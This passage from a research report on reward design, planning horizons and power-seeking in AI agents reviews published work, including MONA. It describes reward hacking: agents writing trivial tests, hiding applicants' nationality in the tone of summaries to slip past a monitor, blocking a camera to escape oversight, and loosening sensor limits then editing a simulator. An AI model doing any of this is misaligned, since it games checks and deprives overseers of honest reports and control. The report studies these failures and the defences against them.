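| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training without weights gave a lower average loss for every condition, by between 1.4% and 27%. For every condition except infiltration, its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The effect on the human's payoff was much smaller, at 5.8% for pneumonia and zero for two of the conditions. Autor and colleagues expected this, because a more accurate probability often leads to the same decision.

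The weights still had to be applied at some stage, because a model trained without them and left uncorrected did significantly worse on the weighted objectives than one trained with them. The model learns better with the simpler goal of predicting accurate probabilities, and the human's objective should be applied when using those probabilities to make decisions. When priorities change, the engineer can then apply a new ratio to the same model instead of retraining it.

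A simpler statistical explanation would also fit the results, which is that weighting one class so heavily makes training depend on a small part of the data. By the usual formula for effective sample size, weighting one of ten equally common classes 99 to 1 leaves about as much information as an unweighted sample of 12% of the images. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, the textbook result that unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is uniform. They reply that, if this were the cause, unweighted training would win even without the correction. That reply seems too quick, because an uncorrected model is trained for a different objective and would do badly on the weighted one however precise it was. The remedy is the same whether the cause is statistical or a matter of incentives.

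These are classifiers, and their only investment is in accuracy during training. They have no later periods to prepare for, and Autor and colleagues say their analysis leaves out sequential settings. The remedy also needs a clear separation between a model's predictions and its actions. Somebody can reweight a classifier's probability afterwards, but a coding agent that fixes the booking site produces a patch rather than a probability, so the company cannot apply its concern for next year's maintenance afterwards.

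### Rewards that pay for a skill before it is useful

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had reached a similar conclusion sixteen years earlier for reinforcement learning agents, which do act over time. An animal's *fitness* is its reproductive success, but animals pursue food, warmth and play rather than fitness, because evolution has made those things rewarding. The paper defines the *optimal reward* for a given agent as the reward function that produces the highest average fitness, across the environments the agent might be born into, when the agent learns from it throughout its life. In this report's terms, fitness is the principal's payoff and the reward is the proxy objective.

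One of their experiments is about investment. A simulated agent lives on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box may hold food. Once the agent opens the box, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. The agent gains one unit of fitness each time it eats. In one version of the experiment, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and food appears only after step 10,000, so nothing it does before then can raise its fitness.

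Singh and colleagues simulated whole lifetimes under each of 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalised the agent by 0.05 on most steps when it was hungry, but by only 0.01 when it was hungry and had a box half open. There was no food in the first half of the lifetime, so opening boxes was the only way to reduce the penalty, and the agent learned to do it. When food arrived, it immediately ate at nearly its full rate. An agent with the best reward based on eating alone began learning to open boxes only at step 10,000.

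A longer time horizon would not have produced this practice. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, food 10,000 steps away would have counted for about 10⁻⁴⁴ of its value. But even without discounting, the agent had never encountered food and could not have known that boxes would one day contain it. The reward reflected the designer's knowledge, which the agent lacked, that food turns up in boxes in all these environments.

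In their other experiment, an agent gained fitness only from eating but could not eat while thirsty. The best reward again included something with no direct fitness value, a penalty for thirst. The best size for this penalty was 0.04, and only penalties close to that size beat the best reward that ignored thirst. With some of the larger penalties, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

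### Planners that cannot see far enough

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that giving an agent a reward other than the designer's own goal helps by making up for some limit in the agent, and that an agent without limits would do best with the designer's goal. In their first test, a simulated bird hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors, and the designer's goal was for it to eat as many as possible. The bird planned a fixed number of moves ahead, from none to nine. When the worm was further away than the bird could plan, every direction looked equally good and the bird wandered at random.

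The alternative reward rewarded the bird for eating and for taking actions it had not taken recently in the same place, which made its search systematic. At intermediate planning depths, the bird did much better with this reward, in some cases as well as a bird that cared only about worms and planned two moves further ahead. When the bird did not plan at all, neither reward made any difference. When it planned eight or more moves ahead, it could always find a path to the worm, and the designer's own goal was already optimal.

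The gap was much larger in a second test, where the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167. With the best alternative reward, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate one every 9.

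These experiments are small, and each was a search for the reward that suited a particular limit, but the rewards transferred to some extent. In a pair of worlds where the bird's model was wrong in places, Sorg and colleagues rewarded it for avoiding those places. With a reward tuned in one world, the bird got 0.078 worms a step in the other, compared with 0.081 with the reward tuned there and 0.034 when it was rewarded only for worms.

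Researchers call the search for such rewards the optimal reward problem, which is the subject of Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). The 2010 experiments also imply that the case for a different objective weakens as agents get better at planning. For example, a special reward for tidiness helps less if a model can work out the consequences of neglecting a codebase. But better planning would not remove every limit, since even a perfect planner would not have known about the food in the boxes.

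### A bonus for training in the ten-round example

The ten-round example from the first section can show how much a designer gains from the right bonus and loses from the wrong one. In that example, an agent that counted only the next three rounds never trained. Suppose the designer adds a bonus b to the agent's objective for every round of training. The bonus is only a number in the objective and the principal doesn't pay it, so the principal's result is still the value of the work done.

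Working for three rounds earns the agent 3s, where s is its current skill. Training once and then working twice earns b + 2(s + 0.1(1 − s)). Training comes out ahead when

b > 1.2s − 0.2

This condition is the same for plans with two or three rounds of training. At the starting skill of 0.2, the agent needs a bonus of more than 0.04 to train. As it becomes more skilled, it gives up more income by training, so it needs a larger bonus.

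With a bonus of 0.25, the agent trains three times. Its skill is then 0.417, and it would need a bonus of 0.30 to train again, so it works for the remaining seven rounds. The principal gets 2.92, the most any plan can deliver. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent trains seven times and works for only three rounds. The principal gets 1.85, less than the 2.00 it would get with no bonus.

| Bonus per round of training | Rounds spent training | Principal's result in ten rounds |
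|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.04 to 0.14 | 1 | 2.52 |
| 0.14 to 0.22 | 2 | 2.82 |
| 0.22 to 0.30 | 3 | 2.92 |
| 0.30 to 0.37 | 4 | 2.85 |
| 0.37 to 0.43 | 5 | 2.64 |
| 0.43 to 0.49 | 6 | 2.30 |
| 0.49 to 0.54 | 7 | 1.85 |

Any bonus between 0.04 and 0.49 is better than none, but only those between 0.22 and 0.30 give the best result.

The right bonus also depends on the agent. An agent that already counts all ten rounds trains three times without a bonus. With the 0.25 bonus that corrected the three-round agent's behavior, it trains five times, and the principal's result falls from 2.92 to 2.64. A company that tunes a bonus to one model could get worse results if it keeps that bonus after switching to a model that looks further ahead.

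The example also assumes that a round of training always raises skill. In practice, a designer usually has to reward what looks like investment, whether or not it is. For example, a bonus for each new test would reward a coding agent for tests that add no coverage. Such tests were common in the pull-request research described in the first section.

### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

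Badly chosen bonuses have long caused problems in reinforcement learning. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several such bugs to the form of the added reward and identifies a form that avoids them.

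The designer first picks a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state of the world a score, such as its closeness to the goal. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel one another:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

When the bonuses are added up, every score after the first cancels out, leaving only the score of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. Every plan's total shifts by the same amount, so the bonus doesn't change which plan is best. The cyclist loses on one half of the circle what it gained on the other. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best plan in every environment.

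The training bonus in the ten-round example nearly fits this form. Let Φ be 0.25 times the number of rounds the agent has trained so far, so that each round of training raises Φ by the 0.25 bonus. But in a task of fixed length, Φ has to return to zero when the task finishes, so the designer must also take back all the bonuses in round ten. With that change, the agent that counts all ten rounds gains nothing from extra training and goes back to training three times. The three-round agent also trains three times, because it finishes training long before the repayment falls within the three rounds it counts. The principal gets 2.92 from either agent and no longer has to know which one it has.

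But the theorem is about what is best over the whole period, which a short-sighted agent does not pursue. With a bonus of 0.5, the three-round agent trains seven times whether or not the designer takes the money back at the end.

The ideal potential of a state is the most that the agent could still earn from it. At the start of the example this is 2.92. A round of training leaves it at 2.92, so the shaped reward for training is zero. A round of work earns 0.20 but lowers the potential to 2.50, so its shaped reward is −0.22. Even an agent that cared only about the present round would train. After three rounds of training, the shaped reward is zero for work and −0.07 for training, so the agent switches to work at the optimal time. A myopic objective is then enough for optimal investment, but the designer must already have solved the agent's problem to write this potential down.

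Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that safe bonuses may also do very little. Earlier work had shown that in Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with different estimates. Gupta and colleagues proved that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, the shaping does not change the average update and can make individual updates noisier. Their proof applies to learners that add up rewards to the end of the task. The three-round agent responds to its bonus because it stops adding up rewards before then.

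### Shorter horizons when the agent's model is wrong

A designer can also keep the rewards unchanged and have the agent plan over a shorter period than the principal cares about. This usually saves computation. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that planning over a shorter period can also lead to better decisions, even when computation is unlimited.

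Their agent estimates from data how the world responds to its actions, then picks the policy (the rule for what to do in each state) that is best under those estimates. A policy can look best by accident, and this is more likely when there are more candidate policies. Jiang and colleagues proved that the planning discount factor γ controls the number of candidates. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, barring ties. As γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal in some world with the same rewards only grows. In a problem with ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

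With high probability, the loss from planning at γ, when the true discount factor is the larger γₑ, is at most

(γₑ − γ)R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, n is the number of times the agent has seen each action tried in each state, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from neglecting late rewards, and it disappears when γ = γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ, which rises as data accumulate.

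Jiang and colleagues then tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. On average, the best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99. The pattern was the same for a search algorithm that had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times: the best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of simulated runs went from 5,000 to 100,000. They also got close to the best result by testing candidate horizons on data they had held back, so designers don't need to know the right horizon in advance.

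Suppose the agent in the ten-round example has the principal's own objective but believes that each round of training closes a fifth of the gap to perfect skill, when it really closes a tenth, and never corrects the belief. If it plans over all ten rounds, it trains five times and the principal gets 2.64. If it plans only four rounds ahead, it trains three times and the principal gets 2.92, because the shorter horizon offsets its overestimate of training. If it had correctly believed that each round closes a tenth of the gap, planning four rounds ahead would have led it to train only once, and the principal would have got 2.52.

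Scarce data can make an agent's estimates too high or too low, but a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Plans that depend on distant results leave more room for such overestimates. An agent with little experience of what its investments yield may therefore serve the principal better if it doesn't plan too far ahead. This argument is separate from the one for short horizons as a safeguard, which applies even to an agent that predicts perfectly.

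### Reward design since 2023

Newer research has made the choice of reward more automatic. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), develops rewards that speed up learning in three settings. In the first, a teacher who already knows the best policy writes the reward once. In the second, the teacher keeps rewriting the reward as the learner's behaviour changes. In the third, the agent designs its own reward as it learns. A reward that changes with the learner would suit the ten-round example, where the bonus that helps a short-sighted agent harms a far-sighted one.

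Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a designer can express as a running total of rewards given at each step. The goal has to satisfy the four standard axioms of rational preference and a fifth about time. The fifth requires that adding the same step before two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor acts as a discount factor and may vary from step to step.

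Some ordinary goals fail the fifth axiom. Suppose the booking company judges a year by its worst day. Whether the coming months are good or merely fair then matters a lot if today is fine, but not at all if today is already a disaster. How much today shrinks the gap between two futures therefore depends on the futures themselves. A reward computed from the latest step alone cannot express this goal, so a designer limited to such rewards cannot give the agent the principal's exact payoff and has to use a stand-in. The alternative is to compute the reward from the record so far.

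Gupta and colleagues combine several of these ideas. A designer supplies the true reward, which may come late and rarely, and a set of helpful hints that may be wrong. One process trains the agent on a learned mixture of the two. A second process adjusts the mixture, and also the agent's discount factor, to maximise

J − λγ

where J is the trained agent's performance on the true reward, γ is the discount factor it trained with and λ sets the price of a long horizon. The term λγ favours rewards that lead to good long-run results even when the agent looks only a short way ahead. If a hint turns out to mislead the agent, the second process can reduce its weight to zero. They report good results on tasks of varying size, including cases where the hints were harmful.

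In this method the agent can be quite short-sighted, because the process that tunes its reward optimises for long-term results. But that process requires measuring J, just as Singh and colleagues had to count what each simulated agent had eaten by the end of its life. For the booking company, J would include next year's maintenance bill, and the designer has to choose a reward before that bill arrives. The designer would usually judge rewards by another proxy instead, and if that proxy leaves out maintenance, the search will favour rewards that neglect maintenance too.

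## The view that short horizons are a safeguard against too much capability-seeking

In the ten-round example, the agent whose objective counted a hundred rounds spent all ten of the principal's rounds training, and the principal got nothing. People who defend short horizons worry that the principal may also lose control of the agent if the capability it builds up includes money, computing power or the means to stop anyone switching it off. An agent whose objective stops at the end of the task gains nothing from gathering these things for use afterwards.

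### Why long-run goals favour capability

An agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible over the next century would have reason to get money to buy more wire, improve its skills to speed up production, and avoid being switched off, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. The same reasons apply to an agent trying to cure a disease or keep a website running. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a well-known form in 2012. His *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them, whether or not they like power. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, suspect that people who argue this way are projecting human drives onto machines.

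Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a fixed reward per step. They vary the rewards while keeping the connections between states the same, and ask what an optimal agent would do.

For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a hall with nine rooms, where it picks one and stays for good. Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions and scaled to a reward per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single state, while the hall has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest reward among the nine rooms.

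With a discount factor γ of 1, the agent here maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the place where it ends up matters. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any room makes that room the best place instead. If the ten final places all have different rewards, nine out of ten rearrangements of those rewards send the agent to the right.

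The theorem generalises this counting argument. It compares two sets of lasting outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and neither overlaps with the other outcomes that could be best. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements lead the agent to the larger set as to the smaller one. Since a shutdown state leads nowhere else, optimal agents tend to avoid it.

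### What the discount factor does

With the random rewards above, the chance that going right is optimal works out at

0.5 + 0.4γ

This is 50% for a myopic agent, which compares only the reward of the hall with the reward of shutdown. It rises to 70% at γ = 0.5, 86% at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 1. In this example, shortening the horizon reduces the tendency to avoid shutdown, but only a very short horizon removes most of it.

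The results are weaker for discount factors below 1, because one-off costs then count. If the hall is unpleasant enough, an impatient agent will prefer shutdown however good the rooms are. Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor, but their proof covers only cases where the futures available after one choice include an exact copy, step by step, of those available after the other. They also proved that power changes continuously with the discount factor γ, so an action that gains more power than another at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents with discount factors near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at other people's expense.

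The theorem also covers only optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world, and trained agents are rarely optimal. "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements, each counted equally, whereas designers choose rewards carefully and might choose one of the rare ones that make shutdown attractive. Turner and colleagues concede this, but doubt that such rewards are easy to write. Their notion of power is also about the agent's own options, so it includes both skill and control over other people's money. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that practises from one that steals, and gives little help to a principal who wants only the first.

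### Objectives that score outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) starts from the difficulty designers have in writing objectives. It calls an objective *consequentialist* if the objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when a model learns to copy what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

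The paper's running example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can forbid either trick after seeing it but cannot list every such trick beforehand.

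In the model, an outcome is a whole future, and the agent knows exactly how its actions lead to outcomes. It picks whatever maximises the proxy. The paper compares the result with two benchmarks:

- The *contemporary value* is the most the designer can expect from a policy chosen in complete ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is what the designer can expect when a highly capable agent optimises an arbitrary objective. The paper takes this to be far worse, because the agent rearranges the world for a purpose unrelated to anything the designer wants.

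It calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the two. The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the designer's true preferences to stay above that threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / a) × D(v ‖ u)

D(v ‖ u) = v log₂(v / u) + (1 − v) log₂[(1 − v) / (1 − u)]

Here v is the safety threshold and u is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. The term a is *attainability*, the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where that average is highest. D is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The designer has to supply about 1/a times that much information, because most of the safe outcomes on any list will be impossible in the actual environment, and the list must be long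 enough to include one that is possible.

The bound is less daunting with ordinary numbers. If v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, the proxy needs about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about someone's preferences, but not an absurd amount. The paper reaches a prohibitive total by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and multiplying by millions or billions. But D measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to write one out in full. For D to reach a terabyte with v at 0.5, u would have to be zero to trillions of decimal places.

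The theorem also assumes that learning how much the designer likes one outcome gives no information about how much they like any other. Real preferences are related, so a utility company that dislikes one blackout dislikes them all. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that the designer values equally, and argues that a group may be about as hard to attain as a single outcome. That holds if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. It seems wrong for broad groups such as "the grid keeps running and nobody tampers with the sensors", which a capable agent could bring about almost anywhere. For a designer with such preferences, a is close to 1 and the bound almost disappears. The danger the theorem proves therefore depends on how finely human preferences divide up the possible futures. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to later work.

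Its second result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that pursues the proxy but is penalised for moving away from ignorant behaviour. However little information the proxy carries, some proxy and some strength of optimisation beat the contemporary value, provided that some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. The result doesn't give designers a way to find the right strength.

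The paper recommends limiting capability, either by keeping the trained model close to a base model or by stopping training early. It also recommends updating the objective as the agent works, using the designer's feedback and the agent's own questions. It does not specifically recommend short horizons. But a long-run objective is a consequentialist objective with very many futures to choose from. Defenders of short horizons propose a remedy close to a deontological objective, which scores each action as the agent takes it.

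### Would an agent want a stronger successor?

The economist Joshua Gans accepts the paperclip story but argues that the agent itself may prevent the takeover. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power and can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in power always brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI keeps gaining power until it is stronger than every human, then takes everything.

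Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. Such a specialist would be stronger than the AI that switched it on, and would use everything it took to gain more power. That would leave no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches the specialist on. The paperclip AI has the same control problem with the specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI. It will still switch on research AIs, because they don't gather power and it can withhold resources from them. All its dealings with people are then voluntary trades, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make them worse off.

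The argument works when improvement means creating a separate agent whose goals the creator cannot control. An AI that trained its successor with methods it could not fully control would be in roughly that position. The argument does not apply to the agent in the ten-round example, which raises its own skill while its objective stays the same. Gans also says the standard worry returns if an AI can improve and still hold itself to its original goal.

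Gans argues that if an AI gave its power-seeking offspring the goal of handing resources back, the offspring would never be certain it had finished, so it would keep accumulating resources. Another gap is that this argument doesn't cover an exact copy of the paperclip AI running on more computers. If the goal is paperclips, no matter which AI makes them, the copy is no threat to the original's goal.

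Gans's agent must also look ahead. It refuses to create the specialist because it foresees losing its resources later and its objective counts that loss. A myopic agent would switch on a stronger AI if somebody rewarded it today for doing so. A designer can't rely on both Gans's safeguard and short horizons at once, because Gans's safeguard needs a long objective horizon.

### Myopic reinforcement learning

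Ordinary reinforcement learning counts future rewards as well as present ones. Myopic reinforcement learning sets the discount factor to zero, so training strengthens an action only if it brings an immediate reward. The agent then has no reason to work towards later rewards, whether by practising a useful skill or by seeking control over its own evaluation. Used alone, myopic training also makes the agent useless at any task whose reward comes at the end.

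Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep the long view while removing that incentive. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method works like this:

1. The designer divides the task into steps, such as one turn of a conversation or one web request. Each step should be small enough for an overseer to judge.
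2. After each step, the agent receives any immediate reward, rᴵ, plus an approval score, rᴬ. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.
3. The training program cuts the record of the whole task into single steps and treats each as a complete episode. A good result at step five therefore does nothing to strengthen what the agent did at step two.

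Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of rewards set out in the first section. At step i, MONA maximises only

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

The overseer has to predict the consequences of a step without observing them. If the approval score depended on what happened afterwards, the agent's objective would again depend on future outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control only the state the action produces and the two rewards for that action. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The proof follows directly from which quantities each objective includes. MONA therefore targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undesired reward. It does not prevent single-step hacks, such as persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one.

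The ten-round example shows how approval can lead a myopic agent to invest. Suppose the overseer would never train if it did the job itself, but knows what skill is worth. Its approval for each step equals what the remaining rounds would yield if the agent only worked from then on. In the first round, working earns 0.20 plus an approval of 1.80, for a total of 2.00, while training earns nothing plus an approval of 2.52, so the agent trains. After three rounds of training, working scores 2.92 and training 2.85, so the agent switches to work. The principal gets 2.92, the best possible result, even though the agent cares only about the present step and the overseer would have produced 2.00 alone.

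Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that perfectly maximises this kind of approval earns at least as much reward as the overseer's own policy would. If the overseer's estimates come from the best possible policy, the agent's behaviour is optimal too. The approval then plays the same role as the ideal potential function in the previous section, and is just as hard to write down.

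### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning could cheat over several steps. In the two tasks that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary reinforcement learning and the method they compared it with received the same step-by-step rewards.

In the first of these, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the model was rewarded when its code passed them. The set had 1,149 problems, 500 of them used for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.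 Later the ordinary agent settled on code that returned a constant. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on their own tests and lower on good-quality held-out tests.

The second task was to decide loan applications. The model first summarised an application, under a monitor that penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Each right answer earned 1 and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

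The MONA agents averaged roughly that. The ordinary agents beat it, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both groups. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants, whom the rigged data rejected. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not.

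The monitor mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, took place on a four-by-four grid with a hole, two boxes and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, at which point the camera would end the episode. But the agent earned 1 for every box in the hole, and it could get both in by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view. The agent lost 0.01 for each step, so blocking the camera was a small investment in freedom from oversight: the agent took extra steps now to earn a second reward later. Of the three hacks, this one is closest to the capability-seeking that worried Omohundro and Bostrom.

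A fully myopic agent with good approval did not block the camera, but agents with longer optimisation horizons did. In a neural-network version, Farquhar and colleagues started with a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA removed the cheating.

The grid was small enough for Farquhar and colleagues to vary the horizon and the quality of the approval separately. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise some horizon gave good performance without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. In a harder version, where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons remained safe because the hack took longer. A designer who doesn't know how long the shortest hack is can't work out the safe horizon from these results, so the researchers advise guessing conservatively.

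Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so the evidence about longer sequences comes from the grid. A further experiment, with two agents bidding in repeated auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the ordinarily trained agents never settled into colluding.

### What it costs, and an attempt to extend it

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. In the loan task it scored 0.4 out of a possible 1, which was what the designers wanted. But when the reward correctly measures what designers want, earning less of it means doing the task worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, so an overseer scoring moves in advance would probably have discouraged it.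 In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended monitoring first. They presented MONA as preparation for agents whose failures people could no longer detect.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rebuilt the grid experiment and calculated the neural-network results from data released by the Google DeepMind team. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did what they intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath did not retrain these agents, so the figures confirm only what is in the original data.

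Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval, which Farquhar and colleagues had computed from the ideal policy, with learned approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a step was to lead to the intended behaviour and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. No agent returned to heavy cheating. The best calibrated one never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. The experiments provide little evidence on whether learned approval is safe, but they suggest that producing good approval is the difficult part of the method.

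### The overseer's foresight as a limit

A MONA agent can do better than its overseer's own plan. In the example above, the overseer got 2.92 from the agent when its own plan would have yielded 2.00. Judging a step is easier than thinking of it, so the agent can try things that the overseer would not have come up with, but it keeps only those that the overseer recognises as good. The overseer's mistakes about investment therefore also become the agent's. If the overseer wrongly believed that training did nothing, the agent would never train and the principal would get 2.00. If the overseer overrated training as much as the mistaken agent in the previous section did, the MONA agent would train too often and the principal would again get 2.64.

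Designers can raise the limit by giving the overseer better foresight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or research teams, which can take their time if training happens offline. But they warn that in the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing it.

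Testing a step by playing out the rest of the task has a similar flaw. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy's decisions through the tone of its summaries, and it started cheating again. Farquhar and colleagues place the options on a scale that runs from approving only steps that would help the overseer finish the task itself to scoring the actual outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

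The designer can also let the agent optimise over a few steps rather than one, with approval covering everything after that. This usually improves performance but makes the agent somewhat less safe, though not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

For the agent to invest, then, somebody else has to value the future. If the booking company's coding agent had been trained with MONA, it would spend the extra hour untangling a module only if an overseer had consistently scored such work highly. The overseer would therefore have to know what clean code is worth to a client next year, and care about it. If an AI firm's reviewers scored patches by whether they passed the tests, both the agent and the approval would be myopic, and the agent would underinvest as the earlier models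 predict.

The ban on using outcomes is especially limiting here, because people usually learn the value of an investment by waiting for its results. If the company finds after a year that a certain kind of clean-up halved its maintenance bill, reviewers can draw a general lesson from that. But the more directly the bill feeds into the agent's reward, the more the agent gains by influencing the bill itself instead of improving the code.

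A myopic training objective does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues say only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, and a model may have longer-range habits from the rest of its training.

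## The view that agents fail to invest because they plan badly

An agent can have the right long-run objective and still act for the short run, as the agent in the ten-round example did when it planned only three rounds ahead. People who think most real agents are like this one expect little from rewriting objectives and would improve the agent's planning instead.

Part of this view's appeal comes from comparing AI agents with human ones. Human agents let their principals down mainly out of self-interest. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal study, finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own, but notes that they often fail to act in their users' interests anyway. If self-interest doesn't explain these failures, a lack of competence is an obvious possible explanation.

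Kolt's examples only partly fit that reading. In some, agents deceive users or use confidential information in ways the user never asked for, and he points out that profit-making companies build the most advanced agents. Such an agent may be serving its maker competently. Another example fits better. A user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say which site to use, which deals to make or how to find customers, so the agent has to work out nearly the whole plan itself.

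### What a short look-ahead can cost

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that when a language model reasons step by step, it mostly picks whichever next action looks best. They also prove how badly an agent can do even if it looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose a task lasts H steps, and the agent adds up the rewards of the next k steps and ignores everything later. Then there are environments in which it falls short of the best plan by at least

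R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward available in a single step and the brackets mean rounding down.

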